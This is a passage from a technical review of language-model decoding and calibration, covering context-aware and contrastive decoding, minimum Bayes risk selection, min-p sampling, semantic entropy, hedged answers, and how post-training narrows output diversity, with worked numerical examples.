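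Lee and colleagues' own rule, factorized contrastive decoding, avoids most of this damage by making two comparisons. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one. Each comparison has its own weight. The rule takes 3.1 times as long as sampling. When a passage did not contain the answer, the share of responses that correctly replied "unknown" rose from 44.1% to 50.0%.

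On the contradicting passages, a high score means the model repeated the passage's false claim. Someone who asks about a contract or a new trial wants the model to follow the document, but the same rule would make a model more likely to repeat an error from an unreliable web page.

A passage that doesn't answer the question can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) describe a model asked when the United States normalized relations with China. Without a passage, it gave the correct date, January 1, 1979, but it changed its answer to 1978 when given a passage that mentioned an announcement that year. Their rule ignores the passage when it barely changes the probabilities and the model's confidence is already high. Otherwise the rule uses the passage, and it applies a contrast only when the model's confidence is still low.

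The rule used the contrast for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and results hardly changed when Tao and Agrawal removed that step. The rule protected answers the model already gave confidently, but it helped much less on a broader set of 100 questions with distracting passages. Llama 3.1 8B got 50% of those questions right with no passage, 29% with one, and 31% with both the passage and the new rule.

None of these studies measured scope, though context-aware decoding might well help with it. Suppose that a model summarizing a trial report has written "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control", and has a 40% chance of adding the trial's 26-week limit and a 60% chance of ending the sentence. Without the report, the limit would be unlikely, so suppose its chance is 5%. At α = 0.5, the strength that Shi and colleagues used for summaries, the chance of including the limit rises from 40% to 70%. Greedy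 decoding would then include the limit, which it would otherwise omit. The rule would do less for a qualifier that is likely even without the report, such as "in adults".

### Image captions and the missing greedy baseline

Experiments on image captions show why the comparison with greedy decoding matters. Several methods contrast the model's normal prediction with one from a degraded input, such as a blurred or noisy image, to try to stop the model from describing objects that are not in the picture. Like DoLa, they discard tokens much less probable than the top one.

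Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this cutoff separately from the contrast. They had three models describe 500 images and measured the share of mentioned objects that were not in the images. The models sampled at T = 1 except in the greedy row.

| Decoding rule | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
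|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 17.3% | 10.4% | 9.1% |
| Contrast with a noisy image, plus cutoff | 17.4% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| Contrast with the least useful parts of the image, plus cutoff | 15.0% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| Cutoff alone | 16.3% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 13.9% | 7.3% | 8.1% |

Greedy decoding did best for every model. For LLaVA, replacing the noisy-image contrast with random numbers of similar size reduced invented objects from 17.4% to 14.1%. This is hard to explain if the contrast was detecting errors. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already traced much of the reported improvement on yes-or-no questions about images to the same cutoff, which makes sampling behave almost like greedy decoding.

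These results support the suppression hypothesis, since the rate of invented objects per object mentioned was lower under greedy decoding than at T = 1. Contrasts between text prompts may still help, though. Lee and colleagues also compared methods under greedy decoding on two of their models, and their rule still led every other method by 2.0 to 3.9 points.

### Choosing the output most like the others

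Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates several candidate outputs, compares each with a set of sampled outputs, and returns the candidate with the highest average similarity. For a candidate y and n sampled outputs r₁ to rₙ, the score is

score(y) = [u(y, r₁) + u(y, r₂) + ... + u(y, rₙ)] ÷ n

where u measures similarity. This can favor a qualified claim even when a bare one is the most common output. Suppose ten samples about the dulaglutide trial all state that the drug improves blood sugar control, but include different limits. Let the similarity of two outputs be the number of statements they share divided by the number of different statements they contain together. Each output is compared with all ten samples, including itself.

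| Limits included | Samples | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.63 |
| Youths | 2 | 0.67 |
| Youths, 26 weeks | 2 | 0.57 |
| Youths, placebo | 2 | 0.57 |

The bare claim is twice as common as any other output, but the rule selects the claim limited to youths because six of the ten samples include that limit. The selected claim omits the duration and the placebo comparison, which appear in only two samples each. Selecting by agreement can therefore recover a qualifier that most samples include, even when they combine it with different details, but it tends to remove one that only a few include.

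The choice also depends on the similarity measure. If u were the share of the candidate's statements that also appear in the sample, the bare claim would score 1.0, because every sample contains its only statement, and the claim about youths would score 0.8. Selecting by agreement can therefore favor overgeneralized claims when the measure penalizes unsupported additions but not omissions.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, applied minimum Bayes risk decoding to news summaries. For each article, they generated 16 candidate summaries and sampled 64 others for comparison. They ranked the candidates by a score weighted 75% for agreement with the samples and 25% for consistency with the article. Across three older summarization models, this raised a separate factuality checker's score from 39.4 to 52.4 on one set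 of articles. Ranking by agreement alone raised it to 47.3.

That gain was relative to random sampling. When the candidates came from a form of beam search, the first-choice summaries scored 68.4 on the same checker, and choosing by agreement alone lowered this to 60.6. The method may mainly remove errors that sampling introduced. It also takes a lot of computation, since it generates 80 summaries for each article and makes 1,024 pairwise comparisons. The study measured factual consistency and general quality but did not count missing qualifiers.

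Self-consistency voting is a simpler version for questions with short answers. It samples several solutions from the model and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the working. In the formula, u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't. Voting can be more accurate than greedy decoding when many moderately probable lines of reasoning lead to the right answer. But when the most probable answer is wrong, as in the "Sydney" example, taking more samples makes voting more likely to return it. Using 20 samples takes roughly 20 times as much computation as generating a single answer.

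For longer answers, a program can split each sample into individual claims and keep those that appear in several samples. In the dulaglutide example, a threshold of at least half of the samples would again keep "youths" and drop the other two limits.

### Varying the randomness within a text

Some rules vary the amount of randomness from token to token. Factual-nucleus sampling is a form of top-p sampling that becomes stricter as a sentence goes on, on the theory that errors are more likely later in a sentence. At the t-th token of a sentence it uses

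pₜ = the larger of ω and p × λ^(t−1)

and it resets to p when a new sentence starts. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and a minimum ω of 0.3, the threshold reaches its minimum at the twelfth token. From then on, any token with a probability of at least 0.3 that is also the most probable one becomes the only option.

This rule is meant to remove errors late in a sentence, but it could also remove a qualifier there that it would allow at the start. Suppose a model opens a sentence with "In youths" with probability 0.4, and otherwise with "Dulaglutide". The threshold is still 0.9 at that point, so both openings remain possible. If the options at the twelfth token were instead "in youths" (0.4) and a full stop (0.6), the model would always produce the full stop.

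Other rules adjust the temperature according to the entropy of the next token's probabilities, and the direction of the adjustment matters. For example, one rule could lower the temperature when the model is uncertain, with T = 1 ÷ (1 + H), where H is the entropy in nats. Another could lower it when the model is nearly certain, with T = H ÷ 0.693. The table shows both rules applied to a choice between two options.

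| | T = 1 | Cooler when uncertain | Cooler when nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a qualifier | 40% | 33.7% | 39.7% |
| Chance of an embellishment | 5% | 2.8% | 0.003% |

With these numbers, the second rule removes nearly all embellishments and barely affects the qualifier. It wouldn't prevent a fabrication that the model picks from many equally likely options, such as a birth date it has never seen. The first rule wouldn't either, because equally likely options stay equally likely at any temperature.

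Entropy also only partly predicts which facts a model will get wrong as temperature rises. Fastowski and colleagues measured the entropy of correct answers and the temperature at which each answer began to fail. Answers with higher entropy tended to fail at lower temperatures, but the average correlation was only −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. They describe an existing entropy-based method as a way to improve fluency and diversity, neither of which is fidelity. Calculating entropy takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities.

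Aboulalaâ explains that typical sampling keeps tokens whose surprisal, the negative logarithm of their probability, is close to the entropy of the whole list, so it can exclude the most probable token. In the example where "improves", "improved" and "may" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats and the surprisals are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. A narrow enough band around the entropy keeps only "improved", the past tense that matches the trial. This match is a coincidence, because the same rule would keep only "improves" if the first two probabilities were swapped.

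### The dispute over min-p sampling

Min-p sampling keeps only tokens whose probability is above a set fraction of the top token's probability. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues reported that it produced better and more varied text than older methods. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed their data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that the evidence did not support this claim.

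The original min-p study left out a third of its human ratings, those for plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues included them and compared min-p with plain and top-p sampling on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 comparisons. After correcting for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at T = 3.

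Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings and running a second human study. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p did better than the other methods in that study only at settings where every method scored worse than at other settings. They also ran a large test on school mathematics problems, trying the same number of settings for each method. Min-p generally did no better than the alternatives, although it scored higher for two of 12 models after they corrected the prompt format.

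The two sides disagree less about high temperatures, where min-p has a clearer advantage. This fits the earlier results on long documents, in which min-p retrieved far more facts than plain sampling at T = 1.5. The advantage has little value for someone who wants accuracy and can choose a lower temperature.

The dispute concerned quality, diversity and mathematics, but Bendre and colleagues' captions provide a small test of fidelity under min-p, because their cutoff is min-p with a fraction of 0.1. At T = 1, the cutoff reduced the share of invented objects in all three models with almost no extra computation, but greedy decoding reduced that share further.

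## Repeated sampling as a measure of confidence

The decoding rules tested so far return a single text, which gives little information about what else the model might have written. Asking the model the same question many times provides some of that information. For base models, the share of samples that agree on an answer is often close to the probability that the answer is right, as long as the samples are drawn at T = 1.

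### What a single greedy answer hides

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France 50 times at T = 1. It answers Paris 35 times and Rome 15 times, so its semantic confidence in Paris is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. Greedy decoding would give Paris whether the split were 35 to 15, 49 to 1 or 26 to 24.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from market research. A model plays a shopper choosing between two brands of diapers, and the price of Pampers drops. The greedy answer switches to Pampers if the probability of choosing Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but stays the same if the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.49, an increase 24 times as large.

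Temperatures between 0 and 1 hide less of the model's uncertainty than a temperature of 0, but they still distort the share of samples that give each answer. At T = 0.5, the probability of Paris rises from 0.7 to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Suppose the model is calibrated at T = 1, so it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. Sampling at T = 0.5 would make it look overconfident by 14 points on those questions, even though its most common answers would be the same. The table assumes that each answer is a single token.

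| | T = 1.5 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples giving the top answer | 64% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Share of top answers that are right | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence, in points | −6 | 0 | 14 | 30 |

The distortion also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other answers. If Rome and Berlin each had 15%, T = 0.5 would raise Paris from 70% to 92%.

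The best temperature for measuring confidence differs from the best one for answering. In the two-answer example, assuming that one of the two answers is always right, a single random sample at T = 1 is correct 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while the most common answer is correct 70% of the time. An application could therefore show the greedy answer and estimate confidence in that answer from separate samples at T = 1.

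Repeated sampling gives only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer to a single question. If the true share is 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way with 50 samples and about 28 with ten.

### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured semantic confidence from 50 samples per question at T = 1. Counting identical strings would have treated "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as different answers even though they mean the same thing, so the researchers grouped the samples in two stages.

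1. They reduced each response to a short standard answer. A text-matching program did this for brief answers and for worked solutions, where only the final answer counts. For full sentences, a second language model extracted the answer.
2. For questions outside mathematics, the second model also judged whether two short answers meant the same thing, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" fell into one group. Mathematical answers did not need this stage, because a program can compare numbers and symbols directly.

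The model's answer is the one shared by the largest group of samples with the same meaning, and its semantic confidence is the fraction of all samples in that group. A model is calibrated if about 70% of its answers are right when this confidence is near 70%, and likewise at every other level.

### Why predicting tokens could produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that semantic confidence should match accuracy, even though next-token training has no explicit target for the meaning of an answer. Their reason is that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next.

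Suppose that on questions where a model has 70% confidence, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. It could improve by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer until they add up to 60%. The part of the loss that depends on this choice would fall as follows:

before: −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696 nats per question

after: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673 nats per question

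Training should already have found a way to reduce the loss that is this simple. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They do not prove that training finds every easy adjustment, nor do they fully prove the remaining step of the argument. They prove weaker claims for both and call the whole mechanism a conjecture.

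The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate from the question alone how often it will give each answer, even if it does not know which answer is right. It needs this estimate early because it would have to start shifting probability at the first token, before the wording of the answer is settled.

This condition should hold for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a hard mathematics problem that the model solves step by step, because the final answer depends on working the model has not yet written. The argument also applies only to training that uses this kind of loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, although calibration is still possible there.

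### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems, at school and competition level, and the other two contained trivia questions and harder factual questions. Every prompt included five example questions with answers, which showed the model whether to reply with a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

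| | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

For base models that answered immediately, calibration did not depend on size or accuracy. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. A small model gets more trivia questions wrong, but its sampled answers also differ from each other more often.

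Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first was the base model. The second was also trained to imitate example responses to instructions, using the same kind of loss as the original training. The third was then trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to train a model to favor the preferred one over the rejected one. This third version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

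This result fits the theory, since preference training does not penalize a model for putting too much probability on one answer. It is more informative than the broad comparison of base and post-trained models, because post-training often combines several methods. However, it comes from a single family of 7-billion-parameter models. The loss of diversity that often follows post-training may be part of the same effect.

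Models were underconfident after step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics because many samples disagreed with the most common final answer, which was almost always right. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, semantic confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is correct. Base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence. For these questions, a temperature below 1 might bring confidence closer to accuracy, which is the opposite of its effect in the Paris example.

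Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They gave five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model a small amount of extra training to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers that the original model would give. Where this prediction was easy to learn, the original model was well calibrated. Calibration was worse where the prediction was hard to learn, which happened with step-by-step reasoning and with the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and response style on one dataset, but the theory predicts it.

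A model that is well calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on other sets of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect calibration to be worse on TruthfulQA, because questions chosen to invite false answers do not resemble the training text as a whole. A model can be right on 55% of all the questions it answers with 55% confidence and still be wrong on a set chosen to resemble the "Sydney" example.

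### Semantic entropy as a warning signal

Semantic confidence takes only the largest group of answers into account. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, uses all of them:

semantic entropy = −[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ... + pₖ ln pₖ]

where p₁ to pₖ are the shares of samples in each group. With 35 answers for Paris and 15 for Rome, it is 0.61 nats. If the 15 wrong answers were instead spread evenly over five cities, it would be 1.09 nats, although semantic confidence would still be 0.7. If all 50 samples agreed, it would be zero.

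An application can use this score to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer. Researchers usually measure how well such a score works by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC measures only how answers are ranked, so halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged.

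Temperature can also change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model's top answer to one question has a probability of 52% and its only rival has 48%. On a second question, the top answer has 50% and ten rivals have 5% each. At T = 1, the model is slightly more confident on the first question. At T = 0.5, its confidence is 54% on the first and 91% on the second. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether errors tend to come from one strong rival or from many weak ones.

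In practice, no single temperature works best for detecting errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. One of its detectors was a classifier that combined measures of disagreement in meaning with token probabilities.

| Dataset | AUROC at T = 0.5 | AUROC at T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (questions with several valid answers) | 0.700 | 0.461 |
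| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.634 | 0.706 |

On HotpotQA, samples disagreed more often at a higher temperature, which gave the detector more evidence of possible errors. AmbigQA includes questions with several acceptable answers, so samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial can be 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction. Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so the exact best temperatures are uncertain.

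Temperature made little difference on trivia over a narrower range. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.816 at T = 0.6, 0.826 at T = 0.8 and 0.821 at T = 1 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Light fine-tuning had a larger effect, raising the AUROC to between 0.85 and 0.88 across the same temperatures.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can expose uncertainty that repeating it does not. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of varying GPT-3.5's answers to 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. One way was to ask the same version of a question six times. Another was to ask six paraphrases once each, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

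| How the samples were drawn | Total samples | AUROC of semantic entropy on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, six times | 6 | 0.756 |
| Six wordings, once each | 6 | 0.803 |
| One wording, 12 times | 12 | 0.801 |
| Four wordings, three times each | 12 | 0.831 |

Six paraphrases were about as useful as twelve repetitions of one wording. The gain from paraphrasing was smaller on a second set of questions, real search engine queries, where six paraphrases raised AUROC from 0.602 to 0.620.

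Changing the temperature could also improve error detection, but accuracy fell when it did, while paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy. Cox and colleagues explain that temperature only reshapes the model's probabilities for one wording of the question. If the model's confidence in an answer comes only from that wording, rephrasing the question can reveal this, whereas a higher temperature mostly adds noise.

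Their comparison of two Llama 2 models suggests that post-training makes this problem worse. They took 12 samples per trivia question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. Using six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. The base model's samples were already informative with one wording, and its AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. These are old models, and AUROC is a ranking score rather than a measure of calibration, although Cox and colleagues call it calibration. The difference is still consistent with the Mistral comparison.

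### Reading confidence from token probabilities

An application can also estimate confidence from the probabilities that the model computes for a single answer, which takes less computation than repeated sampling. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) notes that common systems, including OpenAI's API, usually report these probabilities at T = 1, whatever temperature the user has set. The application can therefore generate text at a low temperature and still read the T = 1 probabilities.

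Their basic score is the average entropy of the leading candidate tokens over the whole answer. This average mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, since a model may give similar probabilities to "It's" and "The capital" as openings when both lead to Paris. They improve the score by learning from labeled answers how much weight to give each rank of candidate.

Sun and Zhang avoid that problem for questions with a fixed list of answers by looking only at the token where the choice is made. They prove that the probabilities at that token, averaged over many runs at T = 1, equal the shares that repeated sampling would eventually give. In their simulated shopping study, this method needed as little as a twentieth of the computation to produce similarly accurate estimates.

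Averaging over runs matters when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose 70% of its solutions lead to 12 and 30% lead to 15, and the final number is nearly certain once the model has written its working. A single greedy run would then show a probability of almost 100% for 12. The proof requires sampling at T = 1 because the 30% is visible only if some runs lead to 15.

### Putting uncertainty into words

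Most users see only a model's sentences, not its samples or probabilities, and Liu and Cohan found the hedges in those sentences unreliable. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to use hedges that match how much their own samples vary.

They built the training data in four steps:

1. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions by plain sampling at T = 1.
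2. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other samples that did not contradict it.
3. They converted that share into a phrase, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% and "unlikely" for 20% to 30%.
4. A second model worked the phrase into the answer.

The process never uses the correct answers. GPT-5 rated how decisive each answer sounded, and the researchers compared that rating with the model's confidence at ten levels, from low to high. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. They call this score "faithfulness", meaning to the model's own uncertainty, not to a source text. The table shows results for the open model OLMo 2 13B.

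| Model and prompt | Decoding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary prompt | Greedy | 0.52 |
| Before training, asked to express uncertainty | Greedy | 0.58 |
| After training | Greedy | 0.78 |
| After training | Plain sampling | 0.76 |
| After training | Top-p (p = 0.7) | 0.80 |

Training raised the score by 0.26, while the three decoding rules differed by only 0.04. A decoding rule can only choose among sentences that the model makes probable, and few of those contained a suitable hedge before training. After training, even a single greedy answer gave the reader some idea of how much the samples would vary. The decoding comparison covers one model and one set of short questions, so the small advantage of top-p may not hold for other models or questions.

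The gains carried over to two other question sets, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy on all three sets was 0.4 to 3.3 points lower than the original model's under the same prompt.

Some of the trained model's answers are odd. The original model named Bruce Beresford without hedging when asked who directed *Two of Us*, while the trained one replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. On about a third of the test questions, the trained model named an answer and called it impossible, the term assigned to confidence of 10% or less. This accurately conveys the model's inconsistency, but "I don't know" would be more helpful.

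A hedge can match the model's samples perfectly and still overstate the chance that the answer is right. Agreement among samples reflects that chance if semantic confidence is calibrated, but Eikema and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, whose samples may agree more often than their accuracy warrants.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, correct for this by rewriting the model's answers. Their system estimates confidence from the wording, the token probabilities or the grouped samples, then adjusts the estimate using a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It looks up hedges that readers would associate with the adjusted figure, and a language model adds them to the answer. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on question sets like those used for the adjustment. If a model's unanimous answers are right only 80% of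 the time, such a system can make them all sound 80% certain, but it can't identify the wrong ones from unanimity alone.

### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all agree with it in meaning. Lowering the temperature produces more of these errors. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 and the only alternative has 0.1, all 15 samples are wrong 21% of the time at T = 1 and 83% of the time at T = 0.5.

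Raising the temperature does not always help repeated sampling expose errors. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.999, almost every sample at T = 1 repeats it. A high enough temperature would make the samples disagree, but it would do the same for a correct answer with the same probabilities, so the level of agreement still would not distinguish the two.

Some of these errors occur even when the model can produce the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly. They then changed the prompt, without trying to trick the model, and looked for wrong answers given with high certainty. They found such errors in 9% to 43% of cases, in both base and instruction-tuned models. These errors were more consistent across prompts than other errors, which limits how many of them paraphrasing could expose.

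Repeated sampling may be least useful for checking the scope of claims. One of Pawar and colleagues' datasets consists of invented financial texts designed to cause particular mistakes in summaries, including dropped qualifiers and overgeneralization. For example, a text might report that use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in one region and quarter, and a summary might drop those limits. For 99% of summaries with an error of any kind, all the samples fell into a single group, so semantic entropy was zero. On AmbigQA, this happened for 39% of errors.

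The 99% partly reflects how the study grouped the samples. It treated two summaries as equivalent if their similarity score passed a threshold, and a summary with a qualifier may score as very similar to one without it. A measure that used the degree of similarity instead of a threshold had an AUROC of 0.750 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for ordinary semantic entropy. For GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC was 0.468, no better than guessing.

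Token probabilities can reveal some of the errors that grouping misses. Among questions where all samples fell into one group, the tokens in the typical wrong answer were more uncertain than those in the typical right one in six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers had tokens that were less uncertain than those in the typical right one. If every sampled summary omits "among retail clients" and the model gives the shortened wording high probability, finding the omission requires comparing the summary with its source.

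## Models compared before and after post-training

When every sampled summary omits the same qualifier, the cause may be training rather than the decoding rule. Post-training can make one way of answering so probable that sampling and greedy decoding produce nearly the same text. This narrowing is called mode collapse, and raising the temperature is a poor way to reverse it.

### How training magnifies small differences in reward

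Much of post-training involves scoring a model's outputs and making the high-scoring ones more probable. The score, or reward, may come from a program that checks answers or from a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the base model. Without this penalty, training can drift toward odd text that scores well.

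Let p(y) be the base model's probability for an output y, q(y) the trained model's probability, R(y) the reward and b the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

Σ q(y) × R(y) − b × Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) ÷ p(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. To find the best q, define

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y) / b) ÷ Z

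where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into the first expression gives

b × ln Z − b × Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) ÷ q*(y)]

The first term does not depend on q. The remaining sum is also a KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*. Perfect training would therefore give each output its base probability times exp(reward / b), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

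The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers two outputs that are equally probable in the base model and differ in reward by 0.1. With b = 0.001, which it describes as a common setting, the output with the higher reward becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as probable as the other.

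Suppose the base model states a bare claim about dulaglutide with probability 0.6 and a qualified one with probability 0.4, and the rewards for the two differ by only 0.01. The table shows the probability of the bare claim after perfect training.

| Penalty strength b | Bare claim scores 0.01 higher | Equal scores | Qualified claim scores 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 60% | 36% |
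| 0.001 | 99.997% | 60% | 0.007% |

Reward training can make a model more or less careful, depending on which claim the graders slightly prefer. The qualified claim becomes more likely than the bare one only if its reward is higher by more than b × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41b.

Rewarding two outputs equally preserves the ratio of their probabilities, so an answer that started out much more likely can still dominate. Suppose a base model gives one correct answer with probability 0.15, another with 0.01, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and rewards both correct ones equally, the first ends up with probability 94% and the second with 6%. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under common settings, including weak penalties and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum tends to concentrate on one kind of answer, even if training works perfectly.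 A stronger penalty can preserve several good answers, but it also leaves more probability on bad ones.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward itself, rather than to weak penalties or too little exploration.

### A preference for familiar text

The people who rate responses may add to the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to favor familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They represent it by adding a term to the reward:

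R(y) = true quality of y + a × ln p(y)

Here a is the strength of the bias, and the base model's log probability stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for q* gives

q*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(true quality / b) × exp[(a / b) × ln p(y)] = p(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(true quality / b)

For outputs of equal true quality, training therefore raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + a/b, which has the same effect as sampling the base model at a temperature of 1 ÷ (1 + a/b). If a is twice b, the power is 3, so sampling the trained model at T = 1 is like sampling the base model at T = 1/3. Cubing the bare claim's probability of 0.6 and the qualified claim's 0.4 gives 0.216 and 0.064. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.77 for the bare claim and 0.23 for the qualified one.

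This built-in temperature applies to whole outputs, so it lowers the total probability of a claim that is split among many possible wordings. In the earlier example, with one bare claim and seven less probable qualified ones, raising the probabilities to the power of 3 cuts the total share of qualified claims from 70% to 21%, whatever words they start with. If all seven start with "In", greedy decoding of the base model produces a qualified claim, but after such training it produces the bare one, even though no rater objected to qualifiers.

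To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset. Raters had scored each response for overall helpfulness and marked the two in each pair as equally correct. Using two base models to measure familiarity, the researchers estimated a at 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07. Both estimates are clearly above zero, but raters may have favored familiar text partly because it was easier to understand, and equal correctness does not rule that out.

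These values must be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before they go into the formula, because they were estimated from the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. For answers of 100 tokens and b = 0.01, a per-token bias of 0.57 gives a power of 1 + 0.57 ÷ (0.01 × 100), or 1.57. Treating 0.57 as a bias on the whole text would give a power of 58. The measurements support the direction of the effect but do not establish its size in a real model.

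### Losses at each stage of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a version from after each training stage. For each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, the researchers drew 16 outputs at T = 0.6 and measured the average distance in meaning between them.

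Three lines of training started from the same base model. The Think line learned to reason step by step before answering, and the Instruct line learned to answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses), direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line received only reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in diversity as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

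| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity while imitating 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models, before any preference or reward training. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model. Imitating examples from more sources restored some of the lost diversity, but preference optimization then removed much of what remained. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns mainly to the training data. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that cause, because the Instruct line started from a model that had already lost diversity.

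The reward formula therefore explains only part of the collapse. It applies to direct preference optimization, which has the same optimum as penalized reward training, but not to imitation. It also does not apply directly to the reinforcement learning stage, because the Olmo developers used no penalty there. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but was less accurate. Its versions scored between 50% and 61% on school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

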